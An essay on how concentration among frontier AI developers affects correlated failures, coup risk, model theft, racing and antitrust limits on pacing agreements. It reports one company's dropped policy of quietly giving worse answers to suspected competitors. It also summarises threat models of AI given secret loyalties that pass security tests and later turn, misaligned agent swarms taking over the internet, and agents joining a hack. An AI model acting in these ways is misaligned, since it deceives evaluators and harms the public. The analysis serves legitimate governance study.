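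Strict oversight could reduce the number of developers. If complying cost $50 million a year, Anthropic could easily absorb it, but a start-up with $100 million in revenue would have to spend half its revenue on compliance. Mehta would set requirements according to capability and footprint, with lighter rules and financial help for small projects. This approach is hard to apply to a small company that builds a model near the frontier. Light rules would let a dangerous model avoid close scrutiny, but full requirements could push the company to leave the market or join a larger rival.

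## Which dangers grow when only a few developers are left, and which shrink?

If strict rules pushed small developers out of the market until only two or three were left, the survivors would probably have less reason to race, but each would be harder for a government to halt. Most other dangers that depend on the number of developers also grow as that number falls.

### One flaw, many failures

Suppose 100 hospitals use AI models to check prescriptions, and each model has a 2 percent chance per year of a flaw that puts it out of action. If every hospital uses the same model, there is a 2 percent chance each year that all 100 lose it at once. If they split evenly among ten models with unrelated flaws, the chance that at least one model fails rises to 18 percent, but each failure affects only ten hospitals, and the rest can help. On average two hospitals a year lose their model in either case,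 but relying on one model makes the failures happen together.

Hospitals have little reason, on their own, to use AI from different developers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing in 2021 that a shared tool can look best to each user even when its correlated failures leave society worse off.

In the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), 96 experts warned that a bug or security hole in a widely used model could cause simultaneous failures in finance, healthcare and other industries, and that nobody had an established method for estimating the damage.

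The example with ten models assumes that different companies' models fail independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this using 71 models' answers to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random from the three wrong options.

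Having the same developer made little difference to how often models made the same mistake. In the paper's regression, two models of average accuracy agree on about 60 percent of the questions they both get wrong if they come from different companies, and 62 percent if they come from the same one. Accuracy matters more, since the figure for different companies rises to about 74 percent when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

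Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that models may fail together because some questions are hard. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated models each get 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones right. Each model is wrong half the time, and both are wrong on 41 percent of the questions. If all the questions were equally hard and each model were still wrong half the time, both would be wrong on 25 percent.

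When Jo and colleagues controlled for question difficulty, much of the apparent similarity between models disappeared, but the result depended on which models they compared. OpenAI's models looked independent when the researchers analysed them alone, because the method treated any question they all got wrong as a hard question. The similarity reappeared when the researchers added other companies' models. The method would therefore miss a blind spot that every model shared.

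A second model is not much use to a hospital as a backup if it fails on the same patients as the first, whether because both learned the same mistake or because those cases were difficult.

A forecasting experiment is similarly ambiguous. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77 (at 1, they would move in lockstep). If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation r, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

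n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three models whose forecast errors have a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and a hundred would be equivalent to only 1.3. Spiro compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but that range comes from other research. The difference between models and people may be smaller than these figures suggest, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction.

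Choosing models that differ from one another reduces errors a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models from 20 providers and found little diversity among them. They then picked groups of five that produced text in unusually different ways and had each group answer questions by majority vote. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups.

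Copies of a single model probably offer even less protection. Tieman and Markou note that hundreds of agents took part in the July hack of Hugging Face and that few refused.

Having several developers protects customers against problems at one company, such as a botched update or a bankruptcy. But developers often rent computing power from the same suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together controlled 67 percent of the world's cloud computing, according to Bengio's report.

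Developers in one country are also subject to the same government. After the United States restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, Britain began reviewing what it would lose without access to American models, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. Having five American developers instead of two would leave Britain just as exposed to an American order covering all frontier models.

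### Who could stop a small group?

A coup normally needs many people, and any of them can refuse or talk. If a plot needs 100 people and each has a 95 percent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that the plot stays secret is under 1 percent. With five people, it is 77 percent.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

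- A head of state or military leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- The head of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty. Military robots, for example, might pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them.
- A few insiders could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its skill at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design to gain power until nobody could stop them.

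The number of developers matters least for the danger of obedient AI soldiers, because a president could buy them from one supplier or from ten. It matters more for secret loyalties. Hadshar and Davidson point out in their Forethought note on a single Western project that fewer independent experts would be in a position to expose them. *AI-Enabled Coups* also recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that a plotter would have to corrupt more than one. Buying from several gets harder as suppliers merge.

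The danger that depends most on a lack of rivals is that insiders keep the best AI for themselves. A company with close competitors has to sell its strongest models or lose customers, so outsiders soon have similar capabilities. A sole developer could hold back its best models for years.

Having more developers also means having more company heads who might be tempted to seize power. But to succeed, anyone who tried would need a much longer lead over rivals than developers have had recently. AI that speeds up its own development might provide that lead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case in which the first project to build AGI becomes, in effect, a world government.

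A bloodless coup that left humans in control of AI could still lead to a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. A coup could also end with the AI in charge, because the plotters would have to trust AI systems that they could not check thoroughly without letting more people into the secret.

These arguments all concern AI that does not exist yet. Nobody has tried such a coup, and there is no good way to estimate how likely one is.

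### One Western project or several?

Forethought's note lists advantages of a single project besides reducing racing among Western companies. Combining the companies' chips could lengthen the American lead over China, which would leave more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. The government would probably give the project its best security, and there would be fewer security systems that could fail.

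Forethought doubts that these gains would be large. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal American models. A government that had created the project to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause, even with a comfortable lead. Bureaucracy and a loss of competing ideas could also slow the project, which might improve safety but would shrink the lead.

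In a 2024 note, Forethought hoped that regulation could temper a race among Western companies, but listed this among the main points on which it could be wrong. That doubt looks more serious in late 2026, with Congress considering little more than modest funding for the agency that tests AI models.

Much of the disagreement depends on how likely people think AI is to escape human control. Suppose a single project would cut that risk by a fifth but add 3 percentage points to the risk of a coup. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 50 percent would expect the project to remove 10 points of risk and add 3. Someone who puts it at 5 percent would expect it to remove only 1 point and add 3. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, below 10 percent, and they acknowledge that a higher estimate could change their conclusion.

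Some people who favour a single project think rising training costs will lead to one anyway, so governments should design it well while they can. Forethought replies that if AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs.

Intermediate designs are also possible. A central project could do only the initial training and the safety tests, then let many companies adapt its models and sell them. Alternatively, several developers could continue under a rule requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Forethought warns that checks on a single project would be a matter of policy, so a government could drop them more easily than it could abolish a rival developer.

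### Who finds the mistakes?

If each of five developers had its own method of keeping AI under control, and each method had an independent 20 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 67 percent. With two developers it would be 36 percent. The advantage of having more developers is smaller if they use similar methods. It also depends on the others adopting the successful method before something goes wrong.

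The philosophy paper *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that using one algorithm for every decision of a given kind makes it more likely that the same people will be shut out everywhere. It gives more weight to the objection that using several algorithms is better for learning. Safety research probably benefits from variety in the same way, because a weakness in one company's approach is easier to notice when another company has tried something else.

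Rivals can also check each other directly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. If the two merged, their models would lose this outside check.

Konwinski is more concerned about researchers who don't work for any of these companies. He writes that universities have almost no access to the state-of-the-art systems their research helped make possible. He also criticizes a policy under which Anthropic could quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI models. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. An outside researcher testing a model under such a policy could mistake deliberately poor answers for the model's real abilities.

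Konwinski wants a publicly and privately funded "research commons" with enough computing power to work at the frontier. He accepts that it could not match the largest companies' budgets, but thinks tighter resources could lead its researchers to find safety methods that richer labs overlook.

Having more companies would not necessarily give these researchers more access, since ten secretive developers could shut them out as easily as two. A law requiring access might do more for independent research than blocking a merger. Open-weight models also let outsiders study a capable system without asking permission.

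### Fewer hands on dangerous models

Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Such safeguards protect the public best when few organizations have these models, since one careless company can give novices the help that the others block.

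Open-weight models limit how much having fewer developers reduces criminal misuse. The best of these models are Chinese and only months behind the frontier, so if the five leading American developers became three, a criminal could still download a capable model about as soon as before. A merger would make more difference if it ended the release of important open-weight models.

Kahn reports opposing views on the concentration of AI from Amodei and Sacks, the former White House adviser. Amodei says that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing power, and that open models only partly solve this because running them also takes computing power. He wants rules that leave room for open models but deal with their specific risks. Sacks replies that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

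Having fewer developers makes it less likely that someone steals a model, provided each company's own risk stays the same. If five companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing their weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 41 percent. With two companies it is 19 percent. But mergers could leave two richer targets, and spies might concentrate on them. If that raised each company's risk from 10 to about 23 percent, the chance of at least one theft would be back to 41 percent.

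Forethought adds that a very large project could be easier to break into than several small ones, because it would have more staff and buildings to protect. It expects merging to protect better against weaker thieves than against China, which would have the skill and a stronger motive to attack a single project. If so, merging would still help keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists.

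Companies can lose control of their weights without a break-in. In early 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. The leak came from the people Meta had trusted with copies, so having fewer developers would not have prevented it.

The effect of concentration on misuse and coups depends on how far everyone else trails the leaders. While the gap is a few months, having fewer leaders does little to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals, and no leader can keep those capabilities to itself for long. If the gap grew to several years, having fewer leaders would protect much better against misuse but would also make it much easier for a small group to seize power.

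| Danger | Effect of having fewer developers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One flaw disables many services | Grows if customers end up on fewer models, though separate developers' models already share many errors | Moderate on shared errors, weak on how much damage they could do |
| A small group seizes power | Grows, most of all when one developer is left | Weak: a plausible argument with no real cases |
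| Safety problems go unnoticed | Probably grows, but outside researchers' access may matter more | Weak: mostly argument and a few examples |
| Criminals or terrorists misuse AI | Shrinks a little while open-weight models trail by only months | Moderate: researchers have measured the gap on several tests |
| Someone steals a model | Probably shrinks for ordinary thieves, unclear for states | Weak: depends on how attackers respond |
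| Racing causes an accident | Shrinks most with the last few mergers, and may barely change in a crowded field | Moderate: most race models agree about a first rival but disagree about later ones |
| A developer becomes too important to halt | Grows | Weak to moderate: banking experience and the Pentagon's slow break with Anthropic |

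## Can rival developers slow down together without merging?

One limit that binds every developer at once might slow the AI race while the companies stay separate. Bank supervisors adopted a common standard in 1988 because each country feared losing business if it tightened its rules alone.

### A floor under every bank

A bank that funds more of its lending with its owners' money is safer but costs more to run. Suppose owners expect a 15 percent return and depositors accept 3 percent. A bank that funds each $100 of loans with $8 from its owners and $92 from depositors must earn $3.96 a year to satisfy both. A bank that uses $4 and $96 needs only $3.48, so it can charge borrowers about half a percentage point less than the safer bank.

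After Mexico and other countries stopped paying their debts in the early 1980s, the US Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that Japanese rivals, which held much less, would take their customers. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard and suggested they might apply it to foreign banks in their markets. Every large bank needed access to New York and London, and Japan soon agreed to it.

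In July 1988 the Basel Committee, made up of supervisors from twelve countries, published the Basel capital accord, a common minimum for bank capital. Banks had to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. Corporate loans counted in full, home mortgages counted at half their value, and the government debt of rich countries did not count. A bank therefore needed $8 of capital for $100 of corporate loans and $4 for $100 of mortgages.

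The Basel Accord left banks free to set their own interest rates, choose their customers and grow. Average capital at large banks in the G10 countries rose from 9.3 percent of risk-weighted assets in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996. Banks also found gaps in the rules. For example, they didn't have to hold capital against promises to lend for less than a year, so they sold 364-day credit lines.

Governments made this agreement, so the banks never had to agree on anything with one another. No government has yet limited the speed of AI development, and it is an open question whether developers could keep to a limit of their own.

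### When would two rivals slow down?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Once the more capable firm's AI goes beyond what safety knowledge can handle, but not before, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time.

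Suppose a firm at full speed gains one step of capability a year, and safety gains half a step. Each step raises the firm's own profits by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10 percent a year. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow by about 5 percent. What happens depends on the yearly danger of running ahead of safety:

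- Below about 5 percent, the extra growth is worth the risk to the firms, and they race.
- Between 5 and 10 percent, both racing and pacing can last. The firms would earn more by pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.
- Above 10 percent, pacing can last and constant racing cannot. A firm in the lead would rather slow down for a while, even against a rival that never does.

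An agreement would help most in the middle range. Even if no court could enforce it, the threat of an endless race after any breach is enough to make each firm keep its word as long as the other does. Without an agreement, a firm that slows down alone loses value. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm slightly ahead loses about 1.5 percent of its value by slowing down while its rival keeps racing.

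Greater danger makes cooperation easier in this model, and so does faster safety research. If safety gained three-quarters of a step a year, the two cutoffs would fall to 2.5 and 5 percent. But firms that are already far beyond the safe level keep racing, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Cooperation also depends on firms believing in the danger, so an executive who thinks the risk is 2 percent a year will race whatever the true figure is.

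### Why secrecy makes it harder

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a case in which each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret for the whole delay and gain a lasting lead before its rival responds.

With the numbers above and future profits discounted at 12 percent a year, pacing survives a delay of up to about three years if the danger is 6 percent, but only about seven months if it is 5.2 percent. If the danger is above 10 percent, pacing survives any delay. The firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, follow their internal research. This version also assumes that a secret model is harmless until its release, which ignores theft and escape.

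Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, and slowing down together is probably harder with more. In the standard theory of price cartels, equal firms can keep prices high only if each values a dollar of profit next period at 50 cents or more today when there are two firms, and at 90 cents or more when there are ten. Having fewer developers would therefore make a safety agreement easier to keep, but it would also make price fixing easier.

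### What one company can achieve alone

Voluntary deals look less promising in Gan's model, where labs race for a prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each lab chooses its speed once and cannot punish a rival that cheats, so a voluntary pledge to slow down does not hold.

Gan also calculates that if one of three labs slows down anyway, to the pace that would be best for all three together, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent. If a common rule held all three labs to that pace, the chance would fall to 6 percent. Slowing down alone achieves 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would.

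A lab that slows down is less likely to lead its rivals to do the same when it has more of them. With two labs, a small slowdown by one always leads the other to slow down too. With three labs, this happens only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would own without it, and with four labs, only if it is worth more than eight times as much. Otherwise the rivals speed up.

A common rule can help even if it is much weaker than the ideal. In this model, if the rule could delay the labs' arrival by at most twelve months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent, with all three labs still competing. Merging them into two would leave it at 53 percent. Both figures depend on Gan's assumption of a 75 percent risk at full speed.

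### From an essay to an accord

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement on pacing. On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face hack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. Amodei feared that such a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

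Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei admitted that some of the coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

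Two days later, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies had joined the call. An executive who backs a slowdown gives up nothing until rivals agree to a limit, so this support shows that the idea is respectable, but not that anyone would slow down.

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, asks each of them for four layers of protection:

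- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord contains no penalties, no limit on speed and no duty to publish audit results, as Gan points out. Its text says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms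 as "police yourselves". Audit quality is another gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors, though her own company sells AI audits.

The audits could still help. In Gan's model, if every lab raised its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, about the same drop as merging three labs into two. The labs would respond by racing faster, which would cancel part of the benefit.

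On November 30, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He still opposed stopping or pausing AI development altogether. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, less than the 60 to 90 days he proposed for the law, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

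The effect of a waiting period depends heavily on its length. If a developer finished a new model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of research about 15 percent of the time, a 60-day wait about two-thirds of the time, and a 90-day wait nearly all of the time. Older models could stay in use during the wait. A waiting period would be easier to check than a limit on research spending, because an evaluator inside the company could see when the company began using each model in research.

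### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal outright ("per se"), including price-fixing and deals between competitors to limit output.

A pact to stop developing and releasing AI models looks a lot like a deal to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that rivals would trust a pact that included firm commitments, notices to one another, inspections and penalties for cheating, but that each of these would also help convict the companies by helping to prove that an agreement exists.

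Even under the rule of reason, a safety argument might fail. An American engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to arguments about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials had promised not to.

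| Design | Antitrust risk | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer slows down on its own | Low, because there is no agreement | Small |
| Developers write safety standards together | Moderate, since courts would probably weigh the benefits | Little, unless the standards delay models |
| Each developer hires the same auditor, whose findings can pause the others | Higher, though easier to defend than a direct pact | Potentially large |
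| Developers sign a pact to pause | Highest, since courts may condemn it outright | Potentially large |
| A law sets the limit | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Large if officials enforce it |

Some cooperation already carries fairly low antitrust risk. Justice Department guidance applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, and companies that register such a venture face ordinary rather than triple damages. Since 1961, the Supreme Court has also protected companies that lobby together for a law, so developers may jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development even where they could not safely agree on a limit among themselves. But the boundary of legal cooperation is unclear enough that even the accord's regular meetings on standards might raise antitrust concerns, as Gan notes.

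The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and they could use new guidance to explain when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. A Senate bill by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, addresses an antitrust exemption. An exemption would let developers agree on a limit, but they would choose the limit themselves. Felstead prefers a statute that requires developers to stop when their models cross set capability thresholds, although he doubts that Congress will pass one soon.

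### Safety pact or cartel?

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports that critics interviewed by NPR fear a slowdown would entrench the leaders just as smaller firms are trying to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh cite similar warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz.

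The critics' argument can hold even if the executives are honest about the danger. Research and training took about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025, so a shared limit would reduce every signatory's largest cost and could be very profitable.

Cooperation between rivals can also hold back safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies had presented the arrangement as joint research, and they settled without a trial. Antitrust officials can also err by pursuing beneficial agreements. In 2019 the department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the federal government was planning. It dropped the case within months, but the investigation could still make a company wary of entering a safety agreement.

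Whether pacing entrenches the leaders depends on whether the rule limits capability or speed. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If the rule caps capability and the leader waits at the cap, the follower catches up in six months. If the rule instead makes both work at half speed, the follower needs a year to reach the leader's current position, so the lead doubles when measured in time. A leader that supports only equal speed limits is therefore asking to keep its lead. The pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model is much closer to a capability cap, because the firm in front waits for its rival.

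Gan gives another reason to treat a pacing rule differently from a price cartel. A cartel sells less to charge more, whereas a limit on capability research frees chips to serve customers, so developers could sell more of their existing models. Customers would still wait longer for better models. Gan concludes that the law could reasonably distinguish research limits from deals on price or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

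A rule that let rival developers slow down together without merging would cover only the safety tests a model must pass, the highest capability it may reach, or how long it must wait before helping to build its successor. Each developer would still set its own prices, choose its customers and decide how much to sell. Developers would send their data to an independent evaluator, not to one another, and the evaluator would tell the others only whether a model had passed. Newcomers could join on the same terms, and the rule would expire unless Congress renewed it.

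In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that qualified outsiders test powerful models and that the government be able to block a release. The government could use this power only against risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, with protections against political favouritism. This answers Karpf's objection better than an exemption would, because the companies would not be judging themselves. But it would need a more capable and independent agency than the United States now has.

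None of these designs binds foreign developers. The United States and Britain could press Japanese banks to accept the Basel standard because those banks needed permission to operate in New York and London. A Chinese company can give away its model's weights without such permission, although it may want paying customers abroad. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly four to ten months, so if American developers alone accepted Gan's twelve-month delay, they could lose their lead before the delay ended. Amodei wants talks with China alongside continued limits on chip exports. In November he welcomed a new hotline that the two governments can use to report AI incidents to each other.
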